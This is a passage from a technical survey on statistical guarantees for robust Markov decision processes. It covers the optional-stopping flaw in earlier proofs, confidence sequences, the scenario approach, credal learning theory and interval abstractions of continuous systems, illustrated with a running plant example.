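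Brázdil and colleagues show that a guarantee is possible without first building a model of the transitions. Their algorithm stores a fixed number of values for each state and action, regardless of the number of possible next states. Their aim was mainly theoretical, and Kueffner and colleagues report that the method needs an extremely large number of samples even on toy examples.

The choice of interval also affects whether nature can remove a transition by giving it probability zero. Bahmani and colleagues claim that learned models are stable. This holds for Clopper-Pearson intervals, whose lower bound is above zero once an outcome has occurred, but not for Hoeffding intervals, which include zero until the outcome's observed frequency exceeds the interval's half-width. In the plant, the Hoeffding lower bound is still zero after 181 direct failures. Suilen and colleagues note that the statistical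 model checking literature has ways to handle intervals that include zero.

### Stopping when the interval looks narrow enough

Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson intervals are valid for a number of samples chosen in advance, but the loop of sampling, inferring and solving computes new intervals after every batch and stops when the result is precise enough. If each round uses the full error probability again, the guarantee no longer follows.

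Recomputing a confidence interval as samples accumulate increases the chance of making an error at some point. Under the usual normal approximation, if someone computes a 95% interval after 100 samples and again after 200, the chance that at least one of them misses the true probability is about 8%. With ten evenly spaced computations, the chance is about 19%.

The stopping rule can also favour intervals that miss the true probability. Suppose the engineers want a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of failure after a repair, and plan to stop sampling once it is narrower than ten percentage points. If the first 36 repairs all succeed, the interval runs from 0 to just under 10% and they stop. If four of the 36 fail, it runs from 3% to 26% and they continue. Sampling can therefore end on a low estimate after a lucky run, before further samples can correct it as they can after an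 unlucky run. The original proofs assumed that the chance of error given that the procedure has stopped equals the chance of error at any fixed time, which is not generally true.

With a single transition and a Hoeffding interval, it is usually harmless to stop sampling once the interval reaches a given width, because the width depends only on the number of samples n and the engineers can calculate the stopping point beforehand. In an MDP, the stopping point depends on the data even with Hoeffding intervals, because the width of the interval for the final value depends on estimates for many transitions.

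Kueffner and colleagues construct an extreme case in which a system reaches its target by making two transitions in a row, the first with unknown probability p and the second with certainty. The procedure samples the second transition so rarely that its interval stays at [0, 1]. Multiplying the two intervals gives a range of [0, U] for the probability of reaching the target, where U is the upper bound on p. If the required precision ε equals p, the procedure stops only when U falls below p, so the final interval excludes the true probability, which is p.

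This will eventually happen with probability 1, by the law of the iterated logarithm. The gap between the observed frequency and the true probability, measured in standard errors, keeps returning to values near √(2 log log n). Those values grow without limit, so the gap will at some point exceed any fixed number of standard errors.

According to Kueffner and colleagues, the error invalidates the correctness proofs in six earlier papers:

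- *Guaranteed Trade-Offs in Dynamic Information Flow Tracking Games* (2021)
- *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022)
- *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022)
- *Strategy Synthesis in Markov Decision Processes under Limited Sampling Access* (2023)
- *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023)
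- *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2024)

Two of the six papers share an author with the paper that criticises them. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems* is also the source of the drone and shuttle models that Bahmani and colleagues used in their experiments.

The published bounds may still be correct even though the proof is invalid. Kueffner and colleagues cite a 2010 analysis that found that stopping by the width of a Clopper-Pearson interval breaks the guarantee for some parameters. But they could not find a case where an existing program based on Hoeffding intervals reliably fails, which they attribute to how conservative those intervals are. The plant example supports this explanation. For an outcome with probability one half, a Hoeffding interval with a nominal error of 0.14% is wrong only about 0.014% of the time at any fixed n, and the fluctuations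 described by the law of the iterated logarithm exceed the interval's half-width only at around e¹⁴⁰⁰ samples. The practical risk for such programs may therefore be small, but nobody has bounded it, so they still lack a guarantee.

### Sharing the error over time

One fix is to divide the error probability δ among the looks at the data as well as among the transitions. The number of looks can be unlimited, as long as their shares add up to at most δ. For example, the i-th look could receive δ/2ⁱ or 6δ/(π²i²).

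By the hundredth look, the halving rule makes the plant's Hoeffding intervals 3.3 times as wide as a single look would, while the squared rule makes them only 1.5 times as wide. If the engineers look after every 100 samples, the halving rule shrinks each look's share so quickly that the half-width never falls below 0.059, however much data they collect. Spacing the looks exponentially further apart avoids this, but the bounds then stay fixed for longer and longer between looks.

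Kueffner and colleagues consider only one earlier method of this kind sound. It comes from a 2019 paper by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger and used the halving rule, but the original program contained a bug and did not divide the error properly.

### Confidence sequences and test martingales

Dividing the error treats every look as a separate experiment, although successive looks share most of their data. A confidence sequence takes advantage of this overlap. It is a stream of intervals C₁, C₂, and so on, one after each sample, such that

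P(for every n, the true probability is in Cₙ) ≥ 1 − δ

An ordinary confidence interval guarantees only that, for every n, P(the true probability is in Cₙ) ≥ 1 − δ. The loop needs the stronger property that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals are correct for all n at once. This is equivalent to the final interval being correct with probability at least 1 − δ under every possible stopping rule. If all the intervals are correct, so is the one at which sampling stops. Conversely, if the probability that at least one interval is wrong exceeded δ, the rule "stop at the first wrong interval" would produce a wrong final interval with probability above δ.

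One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler betting against each candidate value q of an unknown probability. The gambler starts with $1. Before each sample they predict the probability of each outcome, and after it their wealth is multiplied by

(predicted probability of what happened) / (its probability under q)

If q is the true value, the expected multiplier is 1 for every prediction u, because q × (u/q) + (1 − q) × (1 − u)/(1 − q) = 1. Wealth that starts at 1, is never negative and has this property is called a test martingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The confidence sequence keeps every q against which the gambler's wealth has not exceeded 1/δ.

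Suppose the gambler bets against a 6% failure rate for repairs, and predicts using a beta prior with α = β = 1. If no repair fails, their wealth after n repairs is

1 / ((n + 1) × 0.94ⁿ)

At first they lose money, because they start by predicting a 50% failure rate, and after 15 repairs they have 16 cents. Then the successes start to count against q. With δ = 0.01/7, the wealth has to exceed $700, which happens after 191 successful repairs. The Clopper-Pearson interval needed 118, but only if the engineers fixed that number in advance. The additional 73 repairs allow them to check after every repair and stop at any time. A poor choice of prior would increase the number of repairs needed but would not make the sequence invalid, whereas a Bayesian conclusion depends on the prior.

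Kueffner and colleagues also extend the bet from one probability to the whole distribution over next states, so that they do not have to divide the error among the next states. The resulting set is a Kullback-Leibler ball around the observed frequencies, in the reversed form that does not exclude outcomes missing from the data. To find the lowest expected value of V over this set, nature gives each observed next state r a probability proportional to

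(number of times r occurred) / (η + V(r))

where η is a single number that a computer finds by repeated halving. States with low values gain probability and states with high values lose it. Kueffner and colleagues call this method the value test.

The bounds are valid after every sample, so there is no need to work in batches. Kueffner and colleagues divide the error among the state-action pairs and run one confidence sequence for each pair. After new samples, they update the robust values and use them to direct further sampling towards the actions that currently look best.

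### How many samples this saves

The first comparison of the methods used single distributions with 2 to 50 next states and 100,000 samples from each. The value test was always among the most precise. It was sometimes more precise than Clopper-Pearson intervals valid for only one fixed sample size n, because it bounds the expected value directly instead of bounding every probability first.

They then ran 20 methods on standard verification models with up to 345,120 states, including network protocols and games, and repeated each run ten times. For each model, they divided the number of samples a method needed by the number the best method needed. A method's score was the geometric mean of these ratios, so a method that was the best on every model would score 1.

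| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Value test | 1.3 |
| Test martingales for single transitions, beta prior | 1.5 |
| Batches, squared rule, Clopper-Pearson | 5.9 |
| Batches, halving rule, Clopper-Pearson | 19 |
| Batches, halving rule, Hoeffding | 22 |
| Reimplementation of the 2019 method | 50 |

The paper's claim that its implementation needs 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art comes from the 2019 method's score of 50. That score compares the 2019 method with the best method on each model, which was not always the same one. If only the value test is compared with the 2019 method, the reduction is about 38-fold (50/1.3). On a network protocol with 1,038 states, the 2019 method needed about 390,000 samples and the value test about 21,000.

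Much of the saving comes from sources other than confidence sequences. Replacing Hoeffding with Clopper-Pearson in the halving rule's batches reduces the score only from 22 to 19, while switching to the squared rule, which also uses a different batch schedule, lowers it to 5.9. The 2019 method's data checks are 1,000 times as far apart as those of the other batch methods that use the halving rule, so it can collect many unnecessary samples. The value test needs about 4.5 times fewer samples than the best batch method.

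The scores also depend on how timeouts were counted. Each run had a limit of 120 seconds, and a method that ran out of time was given twice the worst method's sample count. The value test ran out of time on one model, and without that model its score is 1.1. The required precision varied from 0.05 to 0.9 between models, and a failure probability known only to within 0.9 would be useless for certification. The experiments are good evidence of how the methods compare, but they don't show that any of them can establish a tight bound on a large model with few samples.

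### What the guarantee still assumes

The guarantee requires independent samples from one fixed distribution for each state and action. Suppose half of the records come from new plants, where 1% of runs fail directly, and half from worn plants, where 3% do. The pooled frequency is 2%, and the Clopper-Pearson interval from 9,060 samples is 1.6% to 2.5%, which contains neither rate. More data would only narrow the interval around the average. Sets over hidden parameters can represent such differences between plants. The guarantee also does not cover probabilities that change over time, which Kueffner and colleagues leave to future work.

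The modeller must also identify every state correctly. If a faulty sensor sometimes records Degraded as Normal, the counts for Normal mix two distributions, and the resulting bounds describe that mixture instead of a real state. The list of available actions must be complete, because one missing action can greatly change the best achievable value. Continuous measurements such as temperature must be grouped into a finite number of states, which introduces further error.

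With this method, the engineers can compute valid bounds from a fixed set of past records, even if they did not choose how the data were collected, as long as the samples meet the conditions above. The bounds may be wide, however, and the engineers cannot narrow them by sampling the actions that matter most.

Sampling the actions that matter can also be dangerous, because the procedure deliberately explores unsafe states. Collecting 9,060 samples of each action in the Degraded state would cause about 450 failures after repairs and 540 after stops. No operator would accept this in a real plant, so the samples would have to come from a simulator. The 99% confidence would then apply to the simulator's probabilities, and the engineers would need separate evidence of how much those differ from the plant's.

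## Learning uncertainty sets over whole environments

Pooling the records of new and worn plants gives a narrow interval around an average failure rate that neither group has. An operator about to build another plant needs to know how badly a policy might do there, but nobody has measured that plant's probabilities. One way to find out is to treat whole plants as samples, as the earlier methods treated single runs.

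### The scenario approach

Suppose the engineers fix a policy, choose N plants at random and work out the policy's exact failure probability in each. They report the highest of these figures as a bound for the next plant. If more than a fraction ε of all plants do worse than this bound, then all N sampled plants must have come from the rest of the population, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. With confidence 1 − β, the share of plants that do worse is therefore at most the ε that solves

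(1 − ε)ᴺ = β

For 300 plants and 99% confidence, ε is 1.5%. Reducing it to 1% takes 459 plants. The formula does not depend on the number of states or unknown parameters, and the engineers need not know how the probabilities within a plant depend on one another. They must choose the policy before looking at these plants, because a policy fitted to these plants may work better on them than on others.

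The worst plant may be a freak. If the engineers discard the k worst plants and report the highest figure among the rest, ε solves

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = β

where i runs from 0 to k, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i plants out of N. Discarding the ten worst of 300 gives a lower bound on failure, but the share of plants that might exceed it rises to 6.6%.

In practice, the engineers can only estimate the failure probability in each plant. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) extends the scenario approach to this case. The method samples runs in each environment, builds an interval MDP that contains the true MDP with probability at least 1 − γ, and computes the policy's worst case in it. With γ = 0.0001, the chance that all 300 interval models are correct is only 97%, so a guarantee that requires all of them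 to be correct can't reach 99% confidence.

Their solution is to allow for m wrong models. If at most one model is wrong, the highest certified failure probability is still at least as high as the second-highest true one, so it is as if the engineers had discarded one plant. The risk ε then solves the equation above with k = m and

β = η − P(more than m models are wrong)

where η is the total error allowed. For 300 environments, η = 0.01 and m = 1, this gives about 2.2%. The paper reports a slightly more cautious 2.7%, close to the result for m = 2.

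Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method on six standard models. For each model they drew 600 environments, using half to learn a policy and the other half for the guarantee. The exception was Firewire, a network protocol, which had 150 environments for the guarantee. They simulated up to a million runs per environment, then tested each policy in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the probability of success for the first three models and, for Firewire, a probability that the policy is meant to keep low.

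| Model | True worst case in the sample | Certified value | Risk bound | New environments that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone in wind | 0.711 | 0.710 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Aircraft avoiding collision | 0.595 | 0.590 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 0.785 | 0.777 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Firewire | 0.195 | 0.197 | 5.5% | 0.4% |

The certified values are close to the true ones, so not knowing the transition probabilities made little difference once there were enough runs. The gap between the last two columns comes mostly from requiring 99% confidence. On average, a new environment does worse than the worst of 300 sampled ones with probability 1/301, or 0.33%, whatever the distribution.

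Schnitzer and colleagues use Wilson score intervals, which approximate the binomial distribution with a normal one. For very rare transitions, these intervals can miss the true probability more often than the stated γ. Clopper-Pearson intervals would fix this problem. The number of runs needed is a bigger obstacle. Each environment represents something like one day's wind, and a drone can't make a million flights in a day, so the runs have to come from a simulator.

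The approach handles linked probabilities well. If hidden wear varies between plants, each plant has its own value of t, and with enough data its interval model cannot combine one plant's Normal state with another's Degraded state. The policy that always stops would get a bound of about 5.6%, even if the engineers did not know about wear. Merging all the plants into one interval MDP, which is one of the two ways Schnitzer and colleagues learn a policy, would return the bound to 6.2%.

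However, this guarantee is weaker than a worst-case bound over a credal set because it does not limit how bad the remaining environments are. If 2.7% of plants exceed a 5.6% failure rate and always fail, a new plant's overall chance of failure can be as high as 8.1%.

### Robust anytime learning

The scenario approach assumes that each environment stays the same while the engineers sample it. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, wanted a method that could follow a single environment as it changes, and that someone could stop at any time to get a robust policy. Each transition starts with a probability range and a strength n, which works like a number of imagined observations. If the transition then occurs k times in N new samples, both ends of the range move:

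new bound = (n × old bound + k) / (n + N)

The strength has a lower and an upper value. The rule uses the upper value while the data agree with the ranges. If some next state occurs more often than its upper bound, the rule switches to the lower value for all of that action's upper bounds, so they move faster. It does the same for the action's lower bounds if some next state occurs less often than its lower bound.

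Suppose the plant's Normal state starts with the engineers' ranges and strengths of 50 and 500, and 100 new runs include 8 degradations and 2 direct failures. These results agree with the ranges, and the range for direct failure narrows from 1%–5% to 1.2%–4.5%. With 10 direct failures instead, it widens from 1%–5% to 2.5%–8.3%. The estimate should become less certain in this case, because the data conflict with the old range.

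This widening needs at least three possible next states. With only two, when one occurs too often, the other occurs too rarely, so both bounds use the lower strength and the range always narrows.

Suilen and colleagues compared linear updating with Hoeffding intervals, single estimates and the reinforcement learning algorithm UCRL2 on six small problems, with 100 repetitions each. In every problem, linear updating was the first to find an optimal policy, though Hoeffding intervals did about as well on two of them. In one problem, an agent must advance along a chain of 30 states while some actions tend to send it back to the start. Both interval methods chose wrong actions early on but recovered within about 100 runs, while UCRL2 needed more than 100,000. Policies based on single estimates often did worse than their models predicted, while the interval methods' predictions usually erred on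 the cautious side.

Suilen and colleagues capped the strength so that the estimate could follow a changing environment. Suppose an action's chance of success falls from 95% to 5% after 10,000 samples. The estimate needs about 10,000 more samples to move halfway to the new value without a cap, but only eight batches of 100 with a cap of 1,000. When they swapped the chain's transition probabilities partway through the experiment, linear updating was the only method tested that found the best policy both before and after the swap. Lower caps adapted faster. The agent also had to keep trying actions that looked inferior, or it might not have noticed the change.

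The linear rule still has no confidence guarantee. If the probabilities are fixed and there is no cap, the ranges converge to the true values, but they can exclude those values at any finite time. With a starting range of 0 to 1 and a single strength, the rule is Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model and has the same defect, which is that its ranges narrow faster than the sampling error. In the experiments, the ranges started at 0.0001 to 0.9999, with strengths of 5 to 10. After one batch of 1,000 samples of an outcome with probability 0.4, such a range is one percentage point wide and contains the true value only about 23% of the time. During the eight batches after a sudden change, a policy's computed worst case can be badly wrong.

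The 2026 criticism by Kueffner and colleagues concerns the guarantee stated for the Hoeffding variant, the only variant that has one. The procedure recomputes its intervals with the full error probability in every round and may stop when the result meets a threshold. The guarantee would hold if the sample counts were fixed in advance and the intervals were centred on the observed frequencies. In the experiments, the intervals were centred on estimates that also included nine imagined observations of every next state, which Hoeffding's inequality does not cover. The linear variant avoids the criticism only because it has no stated confidence level. Suilen and colleagues left Hoeffding intervals out of the experiment with the swap because the guarantee no longer holds once the distribution changes.

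### Bayesian sets

Prior knowledge can also make the sets smaller. A Bayesian credible region is a set of distributions that has, say, 99% probability under the posterior. Suppose the engineers want to be 99% sure that repairs fail at most 6% of the time, and no repair has failed so far. Without a prior, they need 75 successful repairs. With a uniform prior they need 74, and with a prior worth another 29 successes, perhaps from an older design, they need 45. If the older design is a poor guide to the new one, they still need the 30 repairs they skipped.

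In *Beyond Confidence Regions*, Petrik and Russell (2019) argue against using credible or confidence regions as uncertainty sets, because a set can give a valid bound without containing the true distribution. They use Bayesian inference to choose each set's size and position so that its worst case gives a safe bound. The earlier *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018) reports that such sets can give much tighter estimates of safe returns than methods without a prior.

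In the earlier example with 20 next states, ten of them bad, a set that only has to bound the total probability of the bad states gives a worst case of 51.4%, compared with 53% for the L1 ball and 73% for Hoeffding intervals at the same error level. Most of this gain comes from bounding a single quantity, and hardly any from the prior. Kueffner and colleagues' value test uses the same idea without a prior. Choosing which quantity to bound is difficult because the values of the next states depend on the policy and on the sets chosen elsewhere in the model.

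A Bayesian can look at the data as often as they like, since the posterior does not depend on why sampling stopped. The set's 99% coverage is then an average over possible worlds, weighted by the prior. If the true world has little prior weight, the set may exclude that world most of the time.

### Wasserstein balls and dimension

When outcomes are measurements such as temperature and pressure, engineers can put a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of the recorded data. The ball includes distributions that give probability to unseen outcomes close to recorded ones. But when each outcome includes many measured quantities, the radius needed to contain the true distribution shrinks very slowly as more data is collected.

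Suppose there are d measurements, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and that the truth is uniform over all combinations. Let the distance between two outcomes be the largest difference in any one measurement. To turn the true distribution into the recorded one, every bit of probability has to travel at least as far as the nearest of the n samples, and that distance is on average at least

d / (2(d + 1) n^(1/d))

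No ball with a smaller radius can contain the truth. For a radius of 0.05, the minimum number of samples is as follows.

| Measurements | Samples needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 422 |
| 5 | 40,188 |
| 10 | 3.9 billion |

Halving the radius multiplies these numbers by 2 for every measurement, so by 1,024 when there are ten.

The problem comes from requiring one ball to be right for every quantity at once. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,060 samples are enough to estimate the average of one fixed quantity between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 with 99% confidence, however many measurements the quantity depends on. About 3,800 samples are enough for a list of a million such quantities at once. A verifier who only has to check a short list of policies therefore doesn't need a ball that contains the truth, but a verifier who wants a general-purpose model of the environment does.

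### Credal learning theory

In credal learning theory, a learner takes several training sets, each from a different distribution, and infers a credal set that should contain the next distribution too. Caprio and colleagues describe several ways to build this credal set. One estimates a distribution from each training set, surrounds each estimate with an epsilon-contamination set, and takes the convex hull of them all. Another computes lower probabilities directly from the frequencies in the training sets.

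They then bound the error of a prediction rule. Suppose a learner picks, from a finite list H, a rule that makes the fewest mistakes on n examples, and that some rule on the list is perfect. A classical result holds for any distribution whatever, so it needs no credal set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's error rate is at most

(log |H| + log(1/δ)) / n

With 1,000 rules, 100 examples and δ = 0.01, this bound is 11.5%. If the distribution lies in the credal set, Caprio and colleagues can replace |H| with the number of rules that are bad under at least one corner of the set. The improvement is modest, because a rule drops out of the count only if, roughly speaking, it makes no errors under any corner. Even if 950 of the 1,000 rules dropped out, the bound would fall only to 8.5%.

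These n examples come from the new distribution, so the learner is retraining after the shift. When a rule is trained under one member of the set and used under another, Caprio and colleagues add the set's diameter, the largest total variation distance between any two members. If the diameter is 0.2, the 11.5% becomes 31.5%, and more data from the first distribution does not reduce the added 20 points.

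In *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty*, Cuzzolin (2024) tries to bound a rule's worst error over a whole credal set of distributions. The classical proof relies on a perfect rule making no mistakes on the training data. This step fails for a credal set because a rule that is perfect under one member may err under the member that produced the data. Cuzzolin restores the step by assuming that every member has its own perfect rule. This leaves the harder problem that the training data may not show how a rule performs under other members. For example, a rule that ignores temperature may never err in plants that always run warm, but data from those plants cannot show how it performs in the cold.

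### Does deployment stay inside the set?

Everything credal learning theory adds to the classical bounds depends on the new distribution being in the set. Caprio and colleagues call this a natural assumption when the training sets come from similar tasks. They mention statistical tests for the assumption but leave a guarantee to future work.

Their own numerical example gives reason for doubt. One training set contains three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and the other contains six 5s and two 6s. To avoid ignoring any observation, they set the lower probability of each number to its smallest positive frequency. The number 4 therefore gets a lower probability of 1/3, although it never occurs in the second training set, so the resulting credal set excludes the second training set's observed distribution. The credal set also gives probability zero to every number that neither training set contains.

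A convex hull contains the estimates it was built from, but it may not contain the next distribution. If environments differ in a single number, such as a failure rate, and arrive in random order, the next one falls outside the range of N earlier ones with probability 2/(N + 1), which is 40% for four environments and 10% for 19. The next distribution is more likely to fall outside the hull when there are more outcomes. A distribution over 20 outcomes has 19 free numbers, so the hull of 19 or fewer distributions has no volume, and a new one that varies freely will almost certainly fall outside it. Contamination enlarges the set, but only in certain directions. If the estimates all give cold weather a 40% probability and ε is 0.1, the set excludes any site where cold weather has a probability below 36%.

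The scenario approach provides a guarantee about new environments, but it assumes that they come from the same population as the old ones. The methods differ mainly in where they make such assumptions.

| Method | What the stated confidence ranges over | What has to be true of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals per transition | Repeated samples from one system | Same system, unchanged |
| Scenario approach | Repeated draws of environments and of runs in each | New environment from the same population |
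| Linear updating | No stated confidence | Changes slow enough to follow |
| Bayesian sets | Worlds weighted by the prior, given the data | Same system, and a sound prior |
| Wasserstein balls | Repeated samples from one distribution | Same distribution, or a shift that the radius allows for |
| Credal learning theory | Repeated samples from the new distribution | New distribution inside the set |

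A verifier can allow for some change in the population. If the future population differs from the sampled one by at most δ in total variation, the share of environments that break a scenario bound rises by at most δ. With δ = 0.1, a 2.7% risk rises to at most 12.7%. The old environments contain no information about δ, so the engineers have to justify it from what they know about how the next plants will differ, or sample some of those plants.

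## Large and continuous environments

The plant in the earlier examples has four states, so its engineers can list every transition. They can't do this for a system whose state includes temperatures, positions or speeds, which have infinitely many possible values. To use the robust Bellman equation on such a system, engineers replace it with a finite interval MDP, called an abstraction, whose worst case is at least as bad as the real system's.

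### From a continuous system to an interval MDP

Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2024), in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, describe the standard construction. Divide the region of interest into cells and make each cell a state. For cells s and t and an action a, the probability interval runs from

min over x in s of T(t | x, a)

to

max over x in s of T(t | x, a)

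where T(t | x, a) is the probability that the system moves from the exact point x into cell t. One more state, the sink, covers everything outside the grid.

Suppose a tank's temperature is x degrees above its target. Every hour the deviation halves, then shifts by a random amount drawn uniformly from between −1.5 and 1.5 degrees. The tank fails if the deviation exceeds 2 degrees in either direction. With cells one degree wide, the transitions from the cell between 1 and 2 are as follows.

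| Next cell | From x = 1 | From x = 2 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 to 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 to 1/3 |
| 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 to 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Outside | 0 | 1/6 | 0 to 1/6 |

If the tank starts exactly on target, its true probability of failing within ten hours is about 17.5%. Robust value iteration gives an upper bound of 42% with these four cells, 31% with eight and 24% with sixteen. Each doubling of the number of cells roughly halves the gap between the bound and the true probability. The bounds are too high because they allow for the tank always being at the edge of its cell farthest from the target.

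The bounds can be proved valid by induction on the number of hours left. Suppose that with k hours left, the computed value of each cell is at least the true failure probability from every point in that cell. With k + 1 hours left, a tank at point x moves to the cells with probabilities within the intervals. Its true failure probability is therefore at most the average of the cell values under those probabilities, which is at most the maximum average over all distributions the intervals allow. If there is a controller, it takes the action chosen for the cell that contains the current state.

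This argument needs dynamic uncertainty, where nature can choose new transition probabilities at every step. The true probability of moving between two cells depends on where in the first cell the system is, which changes from one visit to the next. If nature had to keep one choice forever, the model could fail to include the system's true behaviour.

Refining the grid can in principle remove the overestimate. *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Control Synthesis of Stochastic Systems* (2023) proves that, for an arbitrarily small perturbation of the system, some interval abstraction gives a range that contains the true probabilities and lies within the range of the perturbed system. However, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 cells per axis, two variables give 10,000 cells, three give a million, and the six variables for a drone's position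 and velocity give 10¹². Storing one eight-byte value for each of those 10¹² cells would take 8 terabytes, and there are 10²⁴ pairs of cells that might each need an interval.

### Estimating the intervals from data

If engineers do not know the distribution of the disturbances, they also have to estimate the intervals. Badings and colleagues developed a method for linear systems in *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (2021) and *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023). Each action in their abstraction has a target point, and is available in a cell only if, from every point in that cell, some control input would bring the system exactly to the target if there were no noise. The next state is then the target plus noise, wherever in the cell the system started, so a wider cell does not widen the intervals.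 The intervals only have to account for sampling error, which Badings and colleagues bound with the scenario approach.

A heater and cooler that can shift the tank's temperature by up to one degree could cancel the halved deviation from anywhere in the grid, because that deviation is never more than one degree. The next deviation would then be the disturbance alone, which is at most 1.5 degrees, so the tank would never fail. With weaker equipment, this action would not be available in the outermost cells.

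Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, do not assume that the dynamics are known either. They need a Lipschitz constant L instead, which means that two starting points a distance d apart, under the same disturbance, end up at most Ld apart. For the tank, L is 0.5. They then process each recorded transition as follows:

1. Widen the recorded end point into a range that covers where the same disturbance would have taken every other point in the starting cell.
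2. For the lower bound on a transition, count the ranges that lie entirely inside the target cell.
3. For the upper bound, count the ranges that touch the target cell.
4. Turn both counts into Clopper-Pearson bounds, dividing the allowed error among all the bounds.

A record that starts in the middle of a one-degree cell becomes a range half a degree wide, which crosses a cell boundary about half the time. If L is above 1 and the cells are equal in size, every range is too wide to fit inside a cell, so every lower bound within the grid is zero, however fine the grid is. Bahmani and colleagues also attribute zeros in their intervals to this widening, which can add transitions that never occurred in the data. Such zeros let nature remove transitions that the controller needs.

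The method's confidence level covers all policies at once, so engineers can choose a policy using the same data. But they have to know L, and an L that is too small invalidates the bounds. They also have to fix the number of samples in advance, for the reason Kueffner and colleagues gave.

### Learned dynamics and published cases

Another approach is to fit a model to the data and then abstract the model. If the model is a neural network that predicts the next state, engineers compute a range for its output over each cell. A Gaussian process, a statistical method for fitting functions, gives a normal distribution for the next state instead of a single prediction. In either case, the proof applies to the fitted model. Nazeri and colleagues note that guarantees from Gaussian processes depend on assumptions about the unknown function and the noise, and that valid error bounds are hard to get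 when the process's settings are unknown.

The table gives some published results for policies or systems that should reach a target or stay safe. The last column gives the average lower and upper bounds on the probability of success. The results for the vehicle and the rooms are from *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025). Mathiesen and colleagues presented the other three in May 2025, using a horizon of ten steps.

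| System | Variables | States | Time | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle with friction | 3 | 27,001 | 13 minutes | 48% to 97% |
| Four heated rooms | 4 | 20,737 | 2 minutes | 86% to 100% |
| Car, Gaussian process model | 3 | 25,600 | 33 seconds | 36% to 71% |
| Pole balanced on a cart, neural model | 4 | 192,000 | 13 minutes | 0.4% to 77% |
| Linear system without control | 7 | 2,097,152 | 3.9 hours | 95% to 100% |

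The seven-variable system is by far the largest of these cases, and its bound is one of the tightest. But it was an easy system, because it is linear, its state returns towards the centre on its own, and eight cells per axis were enough. The neural model of the cart has fewer variables and more than twice as many cells per axis, but its average lower bound of 0.4% is too low to be useful. The complexity of the dynamics therefore matters as well as the number of variables. None of the grids comes close to 100 cells per axis, since the vehicle has 30 and the rooms have 12.

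A controller can perform well even when its bounds are wide. In simulation, the vehicle's controller succeeded 88% of the time on average, while its guaranteed minimum was 48%.

### Tighter sets on the same grid

Part of the vehicle's gap comes from the interval MDP's credal sets, which allow distributions that the real system cannot produce. Gracia and Lahijanian give an example with six cells in a row. They divide the disturbance into five equally likely parts, each of which takes the system to one of two neighbouring cells: 1 or 2, 2 or 3, and so on up to 5 or 6. No part is certain to lead to a given cell, so the lower bound on each cell's probability is zero, and the credal set includes distributions that give cells 5 and 6 no probability. In the real system, cells 5 and 6 together have a probability of at least 1/5, because the last part always leads to one of them.

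Their solution is a set-valued MDP. It assigns each part of the disturbance, with its known probability, to the whole set of cells that it could reach, and nature picks the worst cell in each set. These probabilities are the masses of a belief function. The lower expectation of a value V is

Σ P(c) × (min of V over the cells that c can reach)

where the sum runs over the parts c of the disturbance. This needs no linear programming. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that the resulting bounds are never looser than an interval MDP's for the same division of states and disturbances. For the vehicle, the guarantee rose from 48% to 71%, and the time from 13 to 28 minutes. Their method requires a known distribution of disturbances. It also loses its speed advantage as the number of variables grows, because the sets of reachable cells overlap more.

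### Storing one axis at a time

A factored interval MDP stores probability bounds for each destination segment on each axis, instead of for each destination cell, and multiplies probabilities across the axes when it needs the probability of reaching a cell. Mathiesen and colleagues call their version orthogonally decoupled. With n variables and k cells per axis, Nazeri and colleagues count 2k²ⁿ stored numbers per action for an ordinary interval MDP and 2nkⁿ⁺¹ for a factored one. For k = 100, the counts are as follows.

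| Variables | Ordinary | Factored |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10⁶ |
| 3 | 2 × 10¹² | 6 × 10⁸ |
| 4 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 6 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |

The seven-variable system needed 2.3 gigabytes in this form. Mathiesen and colleagues estimate that a rival tool, which stores every pair, would have needed about 70 terabytes.

Factoring can tighten the bounds too. In the earlier example of two pumps, PRISM's multiplied intervals allowed a distribution in which the second pump fails 56% of the time when the first does. A factored model excludes this because it keeps each pump's range of 10% to 30%. Nazeri and colleagues obtained guarantees up to 25 percentage points higher from factored models than from unfactored models built with the same data, on systems with up to four variables.

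The main limitation is the assumption that disturbances to different variables are independent. A gust that pushes a drone sideways and also tilts it would violate this, unless a change of coordinates separates the effects. Finding nature's exact best choice is also difficult, because the probabilities multiply one another. Mathiesen and colleagues solve for one axis at a time, which in effect lets nature's choice of probabilities for the second axis depend on the outcome on the first. The resulting bound is still valid but can be pessimistic. Factoring reduces memory use, but the running time still grows roughly with the square of the number of cells.

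### Refinement, faster solvers and partial exploration

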